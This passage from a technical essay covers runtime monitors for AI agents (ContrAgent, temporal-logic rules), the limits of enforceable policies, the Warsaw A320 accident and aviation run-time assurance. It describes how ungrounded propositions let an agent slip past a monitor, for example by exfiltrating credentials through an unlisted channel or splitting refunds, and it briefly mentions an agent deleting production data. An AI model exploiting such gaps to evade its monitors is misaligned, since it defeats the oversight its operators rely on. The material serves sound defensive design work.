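| Obtain approval | false | true | irrelevant | Approved | Satisfied so far |
| Propose a $50 refund | true | false | false | Failed | Violated for good |

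Each row of the table takes four steps. First, the agent proposes a tool call, which is the event. Grounding then determines which propositions are true from the call's name and arguments and any counters the monitor keeps. An automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, uses those truth values to move to its next state, and that state determines the verdict. When the agent proposes the $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before the tool runs and removes it from the recorded trace, so the automaton goes back to "Approved". It also sends the agent the rule that the call would have broken, and the agent can then propose a smaller refund.

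A verdict is permanent if no continuation of the run could change it, and provisional otherwise. After the lookup, the rule is only provisionally violated. It would count as violated if the session ended there, because "until" requires an approval at some point, but a later approval would meet that requirement. ContrAgent blocks only permanent violations. If it also blocked provisional ones, it would refuse the lookup and the agent could never start.

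*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) describes the standard method for building such an automaton, a method that treats runs as infinite. A program translates the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying it, then checks whether the automaton accepts any trace starting from each state. It uses the results to build a machine that accepts a finite prefix only if some continuation would satisfy the formula. The program does the same for the formula's negation, and the monitor runs both machines side by side. If the machine for the formula rejects the prefix, the formula is permanently violated. If the machine for the negation rejects it, the formula is permanently satisfied. If both accept, the monitor has no verdict yet.

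As a shortcut, ContrAgent rewrites the formula after each event so that only the unfinished part remains, and it reports a violation when that part simplifies to "false". Its reports are always correct, but they can come some events after the violation became unavoidable.

These definitions explain why a finite prefix can refute "never" but not "eventually". One wipe refutes G ¬wipe, whatever happens afterwards. But no prefix refutes F report, because an agent that has filed no report in a thousand steps might file one at the next step. Conversely, one report proves F report, while no prefix can prove G ¬wipe as long as the agent is still running. Some formulas never receive a permanent verdict. If a forklift must drop off cargo infinitely often, no finite sequence of deliveries and idle periods can prove or refute that it will.

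Many ordinary business rules contain an "eventually". In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, or G(refund → F confirm). ContrAgent keeps this obligation pending, reminds the agent when the session ends, and records a violation if the confirmation still doesn't come. If a session lasts for months, the confirmation could therefore stay pending for months. Adding a deadline solves this. For example, G(refund → X confirm ∨ X X confirm) requires confirmation within two steps, so a monitor can detect a violation at the second step after the refund.

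### What a monitor can enforce

Blocking a violation is harder than reporting one, because the monitor has to act before the run is over. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps of a running program and responds to an imminent violation by stopping the program. The policy must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own. This excludes limits on information flow, because whether one variable reveals another depends on the values they take in other possible runs.
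- If a prefix is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad prefix through in the hope of a later repair.
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, roughly a requirement that nothing bad ever happens. G ¬wipe (never wipe) is a safety property, but F report (eventually report) is not.

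Such a monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose the policy is that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a shared resource. A run breaks this policy at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider notes that if the limit is ten execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the tenth step, although the person waiting then never gets the resource.

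A monitor can always halt the agent, because removing runs never violates a safety property. Allowing no runs at all would still satisfy the property. In Schneider's example, an execution monitor can enforce the policy that a seller, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except provide the service. But the seller can comply by doing nothing, and the stronger policy, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

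Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, rather than only stop the program, can enforce some policies outside this class. ContrAgent can do part of this. If a rule requires a particular tool call immediately after some event, ContrAgent gives the agent the name of the tool and rejects anything else. It cannot force the agent to make the call, so the obligation remains unmet if the session ends first.

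### Events the monitor cannot tell apart

Schneider's conditions concern the policy as written, in terms of its propositions. Those propositions also limit what the monitor can distinguish. The automaton reads only truth values, so two events with the same truth values cause the same transition from every state. The refund monitor has three propositions, so it can distinguish at most 2³, or eight, kinds of event, however many tools its agent has.

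This matters most for rules of the form G(p → q), such as the PocketOS rule about git commands. Any event that grounding does not classify as p passes without further examination.

A temporal-logic formula doesn't need a list of actions, but grounding its propositions often does. Schneider illustrates this with the policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and rejects any Send in the latter. It captures the intended policy only if the proposition Send is true for every way of sending a message, so someone has to find them all, including any hidden deep inside the system. An agent might send data by email, in the address of a web request, in a comment on a shared document or through a synchronised folder. If only calls to the email tool count as Send, the agent can read a file of credentials and post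 it to a website without triggering a violation.

Propositions about values have similar gaps. To stop attackers from redirecting an agent's messages, Xiao and colleagues treat a recipient as untrusted if its address, or a domain within it, appears in a tool's output but not in the user's own messages. This works when the agent copies the address, with or without added text, but it does not track information that the model has rewritten. If a web page spells out an address in words and the agent reassembles it, the proposition "untrusted" may be false even though the address came from the page.

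A rule can instead permit only listed actions:

G(call → look_up ∨ approve ∨ (refund ∧ amount ≤ 42))

The formula requires every tool call to be a lookup, a request for approval or a refund of at most $42. If the agent calls anything else, the right-hand side is false and the monitor blocks the call. Schneider's model of access control likewise rejects any operation for which the caller lacks the necessary right. Under this formula, the monitor refuses an action that the author forgot, which G(p → q) would let through. Which default is better depends on the action and on how much harm a wrong refusal would do.

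A permit-only rule still gives little protection if its list includes a command shell, and it does not limit sequences of permitted calls. The proposition "call" must also be true of everything the agent does, because an action that reaches the outside world without passing through the monitored interface produces no event and therefore no verdict. Schneider requires the monitor's input to be correct and complete, while ContrAgent assumes that the surrounding software reports events faithfully.

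### Four versions of a refund limit

Suppose a shop wants no customer to receive more than $42 from the agent in any form, and that the agent already has approval for refunds. The shop could write the limit in four ways:

- Limit per call: G(refund → amount ≤ 42).
- Listed calls only: the permit-only formula above.
- Running total: G(refund → total ≤ 42), where "total" adds the proposed refund to all earlier ones in the session.
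- Balance: G(gain ≤ 42), where "gain" is how much the customer's money and store credit have grown since the session began, including the expected effect of the proposed call.

| What the agent tries | Limit per call | Listed calls only | Running total | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of $50 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Two refunds of $40 | Both pass | Both pass | Second blocked | Second blocked |
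| $50 of store credit | Passes | Blocked | Passes | Blocked |
| A free replacement worth $50 | Passes | Blocked | Passes | Passes |

The per-call limit blocks the $50 refund, but the two $40 refunds each satisfy the formula, so the customer ends up with $80. The store credit also passes. The agent issues it through another tool, so "refund" is false and the monitor never checks the amount.

The running total prevents repeated refunds from exceeding the limit. The first refund brings the total to $40, and the second would bring it to $80. The monitor has to count the proposed refund before deciding, then subtract it if it blocks the call. Without the subtraction, a refused refund of $50 would use up the whole allowance and block every later refund, however small. ContrAgent's counters work this way.

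Replacing "refund" with a proposition about the balance also covers store credit, because the rule now describes a result instead of an action. The monitor then needs a way to determine what the result will be. ContrAgent's rules for one set of customer-service policies use only tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and Xiao and colleagues left out rules that depend on facts in the shop's database. A monitor could predict the new balance from an action model, but only if somebody has described the store-credit tool. It could instead read the balance after each call, but by then the customer would have the $50, and the monitor could block only the next call.

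The balance rule also blocks too much. If the customer adds $100 of their own money during the session, "gain" exceeds $42 and the rule is permanently violated, although the agent did nothing wrong. The proposition should therefore count only changes the agent caused, which requires tracing each change to its source.

Other gaps remain. A free replacement or a waived fee on the next order leaves the balance unchanged, and a refund paid to a relative raises someone else's balance. If the counters start from zero in each session, as ContrAgent's do, the customer can receive $40 today and another $40 tomorrow. The shop may be fine with that, but the formula doesn't show whether it is. The permit-only rule combined with a running total would block every unwanted run in the table, but it would also block a goodwill credit of $5.

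A monitor can miss more unsafe runs because of missing rules than because of badly grounded propositions. When Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential proposition in their rules for one benchmark, the share of unsafe runs caught rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the rules cover.

### Tasks that no formula can express

A more careful author might hope to close such holes by writing a better formula over the same propositions. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, prove that this is sometimes impossible. They define a task as a set T of complete traces, which record every state, action and observation. They then take a function c that discards some of this detail, for example by keeping only the robot's actions and observations. A task can be stated in the reduced terms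 only if:

c⁻¹(c(T)) = T

This means that if we discard the detail from every trace in T, then collect all the complete traces that match one of the results, we get exactly T back. If the collection contains anything extra, some unwanted trace looks the same as a wanted one, and no formula in the reduced terms can separate them. For the refund monitor, c keeps only the truth values of its three propositions, so a run that ends with $5 of store credit can look identical to one that ends with $500.

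One of their examples is a robot in a corridor of ten cells. It can move left or right, has no sensors and does not know where it started. Its task is to visit the leftmost cell, cell 1. This can be written in terms of positions as F cell_1, but it cannot be stated in terms of the robot's actions, because the same actions can succeed from one starting cell and fail from another. A robot that starts in cell 1 and keeps moving right has visited the cell, while one that starts in cell 2 and does the same never will.

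More detail about positions does not always help. Sakçak and colleagues also give the robot a sensor that measures the distance to the left-hand wall but sometimes returns it with a minus sign. The task is to receive at least one negative reading. A formula about observations can express this easily, but no formula about positions can, because a robot in cell 4 may read either 4 or −4.

A formula about the positions a robot could occupy, given everything it has done and observed, can look exactly like a formula about its true position. F cell_1 might mean that the robot reaches cell 1 or that cell 1 is among the places it could be, depending on the grounding. At PocketOS, a rule against deleting production data would not have stopped the agent if the grounding had relied on the agent's mistaken belief about the volume.

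These results show that particular combinations of robot and task cannot be expressed in particular terms, and they assume finite sets of states, actions and observations. An engineer can often get around these limits by adding a sensor or a proposition, as the shop did with the customer's balance, but must first notice that two runs the monitor cannot distinguish differ in a way that matters.

### When the monitor lacks information

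So far the monitor has had the correct value of every proposition it uses. In practice, a sensor may fail or a message may be incomplete. Ferrando and Malvone observe that a standard monitor treats a proposition missing from an event as false, so it can't distinguish a proposition whose value is unknown from one that is false.

In one example, a simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One formula requires that at some point the rover finds a barrel without a cut and moves on to the next. In the example trace, the first barrel has a cut, but the monitor cannot distinguish a cut from a rust stain, so the event it receives includes neither. The standard monitor treats the missing information as the absence of a cut. When the rover reaches the second barrel, the monitor reports that the formula is permanently satisfied.

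The same trace also produces a false alarm. Another formula forbids the rover from abandoning its mission when there is no gamma radiation. The rover has detected gamma radiation, so it is right to return to base. But the monitor cannot distinguish between types of radiation, so it reports a permanent violation.

Ferrando and Malvone's repair replaces each proposition with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false", so that an event can contain neither. If the monitor cannot distinguish cuts from rust, it records a definite value only when both are present or both are absent. The construction needs an additional automaton for runs whose truth value stays undefined, and the monitor has six possible verdicts instead of three. They prove that whenever this monitor reports that a formula is satisfied or violated, a fully informed monitor would give the same verdict. On the rover's trace,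 both wrong verdicts become inconclusive, and the rover could respond by taking another picture.

The monitor can also use a limited budget to get better information. In the paper's example, distinguishing cuts from rust takes 2 units and distinguishing the types of radiation takes 3. With a budget of 3, the monitor cannot make both distinctions at once, but it can make them in successive periods. The order matters, and in one case looking for the cut first would have caused the monitor to miss a violation.

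This approach requires someone to state in advance which propositions the monitor might confuse. It does not protect against a sensor that gives a definite value to a badly defined proposition.

### The landing at Warsaw

That happened to a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, which landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. An aircraft of this type slows down on the runway with ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift and add drag), thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Using spoilers or reversers like this in flight could cause a crash, so the aircraft's logic locks them until it has landed. For the spoilers, the requirement can be written as:

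G(spoilers → on_ground)

No sensor measures "on ground" directly. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoiler logic treated it as true if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required compression on both sides. The wheel brakes depended on a separate wheel-speed condition.

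The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind. By then a weather front was crossing the airport, the tailwind was well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots, and heavy rain had left water on the runway.

| Time | Distance from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main gear touches down at a ground speed of 170 knots |
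| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main gear registers contact, and the logic unlocks spoilers and reversers |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the end of the runway at 72 knots |

It hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

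The aircraft used 755 metres of runway, more than a quarter of the runway's length, in the nine seconds between the first main gear touching down and the second. It was moving so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress enough to register a landing. The spoilers would have reduced the lift, but the logic prevented them from deploying until the lift had already fallen without them.

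G(spoilers → on_ground) held throughout the landing. Kelly concludes in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that the main systems all functioned to specification but the logic failed against its intent. He calls the underlying requirement, not to use these devices unless the aircraft is on the ground, a good idea that had to be implemented through imperfect sensing. As a result, the specification accepted nine seconds without spoilers, which nobody wanted, and forbade the earlier deployment that would have helped. In Schneider's theory, withholding an action never violates an enforceable policy, even when withholding it is dangerous, as it can be on a wet runway.

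This failure came from an unforeseen situation rather than from an action that a planner invented. Extending the spoilers and reversing the thrust were listed actions with exact conditions, but those conditions did not provide for a fast landing with too little weight on one side. A permit-only rule would not have helped, because the lock was already a rule of that kind.

The commission attributed the accident primarily to the crew's decisions rather than the logic, including the decision to continue the landing when they could still have climbed away. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) later concluded that the report mentions some fundamental causal factors in its body but omits them from its conclusions.

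The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw also found that the crew could not override the lock in an emergency, and recommended that Airbus study the possibility of an override. An override would let the pilots decide whether the aircraft is on the ground. At Warsaw, the pilots made the opposite mistake to the computer's, because they wrongly thought both main gears were on the runway when only the right one had touched down.

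## Aviation assurance: limiting the aircraft's state instead of listing actions

At Warsaw the braking logic met its specification, but the specification was wrong. Aviation engineers now have separate terms for these two findings. They also have an architecture that can keep an aircraft within safe limits without predicting what its software will do. It limits the aircraft's state, such as its position and speed, so engineers don't have to list every action that could lead to a dangerous state. However, it only prevents harms that the chosen state variables reflect.

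### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The Overarching Properties are three properties that a product should have before a regulator approves it for use on an aircraft. They grew out of a workshop that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored in December 2015. In 2025, Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, set them out as follows:

| Property | Statement |
|---|---|
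| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. |
| Correctness | Under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour. |
| Innocuity | If the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact. |

The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the specification that records these needs and constraints. The implementation is the hardware or software submitted for approval, and the foreseeable operating conditions are all known conditions of use, normal and abnormal. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. In that assessment, engineers identify and classify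 possible dangers to the aircraft and its occupants, and show that the design meets its safety objectives.

A specification gap violates Intent. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, considers a product with errors in its requirements. Such a product lacks Intent but may still have Correctness, because it can do what the faulty requirements specify. It may or may not have Innocuity. The lock at Warsaw was such a product. Checking for Innocuity would not have exposed the problem there, because Innocuity applies only to parts that the specification doesn't require, and the specification required the lock.

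Innocuity is more relevant to unlisted actions. If a delivery drone's software can perform a manoeuvre that no requirement mentions, a demonstration of Correctness may not cover it. To claim Innocuity, someone has to show that whatever makes the manoeuvre possible cannot compromise safety.

The definition of Intent leaves a loophole because the desired behaviour includes only what stakeholders have expressed. The Overarching Properties rest on the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want, and an applicant may state this assumption without justifying it. If nobody thought about crowds, the drone's specification can record every wish the stakeholders stated and still allow the drone to hover over a crowd. A good safety assessment should catch the omission, but the Overarching Properties do not cover how to carry out that assessment. Holloway also says that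 the sufficiency of the three properties for approval is an assumption that nobody has yet conclusively demonstrated.

### Code that no test exercises

DO-178C is the usual standard for conventional airborne software. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, summarises its aim as showing that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else". Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised. They then investigate any code that never ran.

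Suppose a drone must release its parcel only when it is over the delivery point and the operator has confirmed. During development, a programmer added a branch that opens the release hook whenever a certain radio channel is active, then forgot about it. No requirement covers the branch, so no requirements-based test triggers it, and the coverage report shows that it never ran. An engineer investigates and deletes it. In other cases, the investigation might reveal a missing test or requirement.

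This works because the unwanted behaviour has its own code. It is much less effective when required code does something undesirable. At Warsaw, tests written from the faulty requirements could have run every line of the lock's code and passed.

Structural coverage also gives engineers very little information about a neural network. A network's code is mostly loops that multiply inputs by learned numbers and add up the results. One ordinary test image can exercise nearly all of that code, so coverage approaches 100% without showing how the network will respond to a different image. Cofer notes that nothing in the source code of such a component can be traced to its design intent. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, gives the same reason for needing new guidance.

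A classical planner has a similar problem, even though people wrote all its code. The search routine that finds a route around a building also finds the route over a playground. Every line may have a requirement and a passing test, but an engineer can't find and remove a line for "fly over the playground" because there isn't one. Likewise, a planner built on a language model uses the same learned numbers to produce both good and harmful plans.

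### Harmless without being fully correct

In an FAA-sponsored project, GE researchers tried to apply the Overarching Properties to neural networks. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a backup power supply that keeps an aircraft's data recorder running for about ten minutes after normal power fails. Two networks estimate the battery's long-term health and remaining charge, which reduces the need to discharge and recharge it for maintenance.

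To show Innocuity directly, the researchers would have had to identify the parts of each network that the requirements did not call for. They found this difficult because a network does not divide into parts with recognisable purposes. Their argument therefore takes an indirect route:

1. The safety assessment identifies every way the component could fail that might have an unacceptable impact.
2. The requirements mitigate the effects of all these failures.
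3. The component satisfies its requirements.

If all three premises hold, no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact. Paul and colleagues call this an ad hoc solution. It removes the need to interpret the network, but the first premise requires a complete list of failures, which can be as hard to produce as a complete list of actions.

Daw and Holloway report that researchers later established Innocuity for the battery-health network but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because the data were not representative enough. In the project's first phase, for example, the training data came from laboratory tests of four batteries, and the network that estimated remaining charge learned from only one of them.

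A component can be harmless even when nobody can fully show that it is correct. Here, a failure could have only minor consequences, and the design did not leave decisions to a network whose inputs fell outside the range of its training data. However, the 2023 argument uses Correctness as a premise, so the later result must rest on a different argument, or on a narrower claim that the component meets the requirements that matter for safety.

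### Run-time assurance

Engineers can apply the same idea to a whole aircraft through run-time assurance, in which an untrusted component flies the aircraft and a trusted monitor can hand control to a trusted backup. An early version appeared in 1998 as the "simplex architecture", and Lui Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity".

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269-21, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing before flight that the untrusted component is itself sound. ASTM developed it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the architecture as it stood shortly before publication. It has five main parts:

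- **Complex function:** the untrusted component, such as a planner or a neural network.
- **Input manager:** a trusted component that checks incoming data before the other trusted components use them.
- **Safety monitor:** a trusted component that compares the aircraft's state, the complex function's behaviour or both with set limits.
- **Switch:** a trusted component that passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor directs.
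- **Recovery function:** a trusted component that brings the aircraft to a safe state or keeps it in one. It may perform less well than the complex function.

The trusted components must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job would normally require. Aviation's levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. If the complex function does a level A job, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A. The complex function does not have to, so developers can use commercial software whose source code they don't have. They can also update it after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

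The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe region, because recovery takes time and space. Recovery starts too late if the trigger threshold is too close to the edge, but a threshold too far inside interrupts flights that would have been safe. Designers must also stop the system from switching rapidly in and out of recovery when the aircraft stays near the threshold.

The designers must then check that monitors and recovery functions cover the complex function's whole intended range of operation, described in terms such as speed or sensor range. Every point in that range needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation at that point. The analysis does not depend on which plan brought the aircraft there, so it stays the same size however many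 plans are possible.

### A geofence

A geofence is a boundary on a map that an aircraft must not cross. Suppose a drone has a top speed of 15 m/s. The monitor and switch take up to 0.5 seconds to act, after which the recovery function brakes at 3 m/s². With speed v, delay t and braking a, the distance the drone needs is:

d = vt + v²/2a = (15 × 0.5) + 15²/(2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m

The monitor must therefore order the switch while the drone is at least 45 m inside the fence. This distance does not depend on the planner's command, so it is the same whether the drone is heading for the fence because of a faulty map, a malicious instruction or a manoeuvre that nobody anticipated.

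The calculation does depend on physical assumptions, and small changes in them matter:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| The figures above | 45 m |
| The measured position may be wrong by 5 m | 50 m |
| The planner can accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay | 53 m |
| A tailwind reduces the braking to 2 m/s² | 64 m |

In the third case, the drone is no longer limited to 15 m/s and reaches 16.5 m/s before it starts to brake. The 45 m margin therefore covers every command only if something the planner cannot override limits the speed. In the last case, a drone with a 45 m margin would go almost 19 m past the fence.

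The margin also excludes flights that people may want. On a square field 200 m wide, a 45 m margin leaves a square 110 m wide, or about 30% of the area. Reducing the top speed to 5 m/s would shrink the margin to 6.7 m and leave about 87%. A monitor could instead calculate the margin from the drone's current speed, which would let the drone fly slowly near the fence. The monitor would have to allow for acceleration during the delay.

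This arrangement would fail if the planner could upload a new fence or bypass the switch by sending commands directly to the motors, even if every trusted component worked perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues require designers to protect the monitor from corruption by untrusted data.

The monitor also has to enforce the right fence. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. The tool proves that a monitor still behaves as written after it is translated into the C programming language. It exposed several bugs in Copilot's translator. In one case, the translated code gave 1 as the sign of zero, although Copilot defines it as 0. Scott and colleagues distinguish this verification from validation, which establishes that the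 monitor enforces the properties people intended. Their proof covers only verification, so it would succeed even for a monitor that enforces a fence around the wrong field.

### Harms that position and speed leave out

A drone can do harm without going near its fence. If it hovers over a crowd in the middle of the field, the monitor classifies it as safe because it is stationary and well inside the boundary. The recovery function could itself create this hazard by braking the drone to a hover above people near the fence.

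Releasing a payload changes neither the drone's position nor its speed at that moment. Suppose the drone is 100 m up, 50 m inside the fence and flying outwards at 15 m/s. If we ignore air resistance, a parcel it drops will fall for about 4.5 seconds and travel 68 m forwards, landing 18 m outside the fence. The drone itself can brake in time to stay inside.

Several other harms are possible within the same limits:

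- The drone films through bedroom windows and sends the pictures to someone.
- It hovers where a medical helicopter needs to land.
- It circles until it has too little charge left to return.
- It follows a person around the field.

Designers can address some of these by monitoring more variables, such as battery charge. They can also set the geofence according to where people are. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German study of cargo delivery by low-flying uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft flies over unpopulated areas, and if it violates its geofence, the run-time assurance system ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. This protects people as long as they are where the map places them, but a map of towns and villages won't show a music festival that opened in a field that morning.

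Payload release is harder to handle because it leaves no room for recovery. The geofence works because the drone must travel some distance after the first sign of trouble before it can do harm, but nobody can recall a falling parcel. The system therefore has to check the release command before carrying it out, so someone has to list release as an action. Deleting a database is similar. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent gives its customers time to recover, much as the 45 m gives the drone room to recover.

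An update can also introduce harms that the original coverage analysis did not consider. Suppose a developer gives the planner control of a winch. If the analysis used only position and speed, repeating it would find no gap, because every point in the drone's range still has a monitor and a recovery function. F3269-21 makes it easier to update the complex function after certification, which is useful when the new version does the same job better, but engineers need to reconsider which variables the monitor measures when an update adds a way to affect the world.

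### Taxiing with an unreliable network

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, applied run-time assurance to a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. The team wanted the aircraft to stay on the pavement without stopping unnecessarily on the runway.

Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline by other methods. The preferred monitor uses satellite navigation. If its signal is missing or its error becomes too large, the system uses a conventional image-processing program that detects the painted line. If both are unavailable, it uses the aircraft's measured acceleration. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's current input resembles its training data, which helps determine when the system resumes normal operation after an intervention.

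The contingency manager uses the selected estimate to order normal speed, slow or halt. Its choice depends on where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest, much as the geofence monitor's does. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft may not have to stop. The team used formal specifications and software to construct the contingency manager and the program that chooses between monitors, with proofs that both programs meet their specifications.

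To simulate unexpected behaviour, the team deliberately trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer concludes that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture prevents this from affecting the system's safety.

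That conclusion holds for the danger the monitors measured, but an aircraft can stay exactly on the centreline and still hit another aircraft. The team next worked on collision avoidance, which required a different monitor, another backup function and assumptions about how other traffic behaves.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the component they guard. For taxiing they largely could, because the danger depends on a distance that conventional instruments can estimate. A monitor for crowds would probably need to recognise people in camera images, which might require another neural network with the same assurance problems as the first. NASA slides describe an even harder case, in which the only specification is a large set of data. Run-time assurance is then ineffective because nobody can state a limit for the monitor to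 enforce.

### Guidance on machine learning in 2026

Aviation's main standard for machine learning is still unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, they planned to publish it in June 2026. The EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

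According to the 2025 presentation, the first issue will apply only to models that learn by supervised training, from examples with known answers, and that stop learning before deployment. It also excludes functions above assurance level C or its equivalents. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second issue. EUROCAE expects to publish in mid-2027 an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

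The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, including those that make decisions automatically under human oversight. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each domain of aviation.

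The FAA has put more emphasis on learning from individual applications. The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for another route to approval. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report that the FAA published in July, extends the GE team's approach to a hypothetical level A system that uses camera images to align an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown. One scenario involves no human. The report covers only networks trained by supervised learning and is not FAA policy.

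None of this work on machine learning addresses a planner that can take unlisted actions. The systems in the GE studies estimate a few defined quantities, such as battery charge or distance from a centreline, and an engineer can compare those estimates with measurements. A planner that chooses among tools has no fixed set of outputs to check this way. If it was trained partly by reinforcement learning, as is common for language-model agents, the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 does not cover it either.

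F3269-21 could accommodate such a planner as a complex function, because the standard doesn't require anyone to trace the planner's choices to requirements. It protects what Nagarajan and colleagues call the "larger system", which the applicant defines with the certification authority. For a delivery drone, the applicant and the authority would have to decide whether that system includes the parcel.

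## Safety-case contracts and the assumptions they leave out

If the system does include the parcel, someone has to show that the drone won't drop it on anyone. In many industries, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Different teams often write different modules of a large safety case, and each module relies on assumptions that other modules or the surroundings have to meet. Contracts record these assumptions. A contract can fail to protect anyone if its author left out an assumption, or if a planner does something that makes one false.

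### Modules and the contracts between them

In their templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a safety case as claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption. For example, the claim that a drone's parcel will not hit anyone might rest on tests of the release hook and an assumption that the delivery point is clear.

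*Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, gives an example with two modules. The first covers the applications on an aircraft's computer and needs support for the claim that the computer's architecture prevents undesired communication between them. The second covers the architecture and offers a claim about partitioning, which keeps programs apart. A safety-case contract records that the second claim supports the first. However, a note further down in the architecture module limits its argument to partitions p and q, so the contract gives no support for keeping an application in a third partition separate.

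Fenn and colleagues therefore include such restrictions in the contract, along with the context each claim inherits from the argument above it. They had tried recording contracts in tables during an industrial case study, but struggled to fit in all the necessary information. The tables also had no place to explain why one claim supports another, so they proposed writing each contract as a small argument of its own.

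In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate distinguish safety-case contracts, which are between arguments, from contracts that describe components. A component's contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. In their example, a program that estimates a truck's fuel level might guarantee accurate output if the sensors give it accurate and timely input. The program has no mass or energy, so it can't hurt anyone directly. But a driver who relies on a wrong gauge may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control without engine power.

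### What it means to meet a contract

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A and G are both sets of behaviours. Let M be the set of behaviours that a component can produce. The component meets the contract if every behaviour in M lies in G or outside A:

M ⊆ G ∪ Aᶜ

The fuel estimator breaks its contract only if its input is accurate and timely but its output is wrong. If a sensor fails, any output satisfies the contract. This is the same implication that let the delivery robot succeed by closing the door. The contract accepts the set S = G ∪ Aᶜ, where Aᶜ is everything outside A, so every unwanted behaviour in which the assumption is false is in S minus D.

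Xiao and colleagues explain that an assumption describes what the environment must supply, while a trigger, such as a refund request, belongs inside the guarantee and creates an obligation during the run.

Contracts are useful because engineers can combine them without examining the components again. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard rule. First, replace each guarantee G with G ∪ Aᶜ, which doesn't change what the contract accepts. The combination of two contracts then has:

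G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ Gᶜ

Suppose a fuel sensor guarantees that its samples are fresh and assumes nothing. The estimator assumes fresh samples and guarantees an accurate reading. Let F be the behaviours with fresh samples and R those with an accurate reading:

1. The sensor's guarantee is F, and the estimator's is R ∪ Fᶜ.
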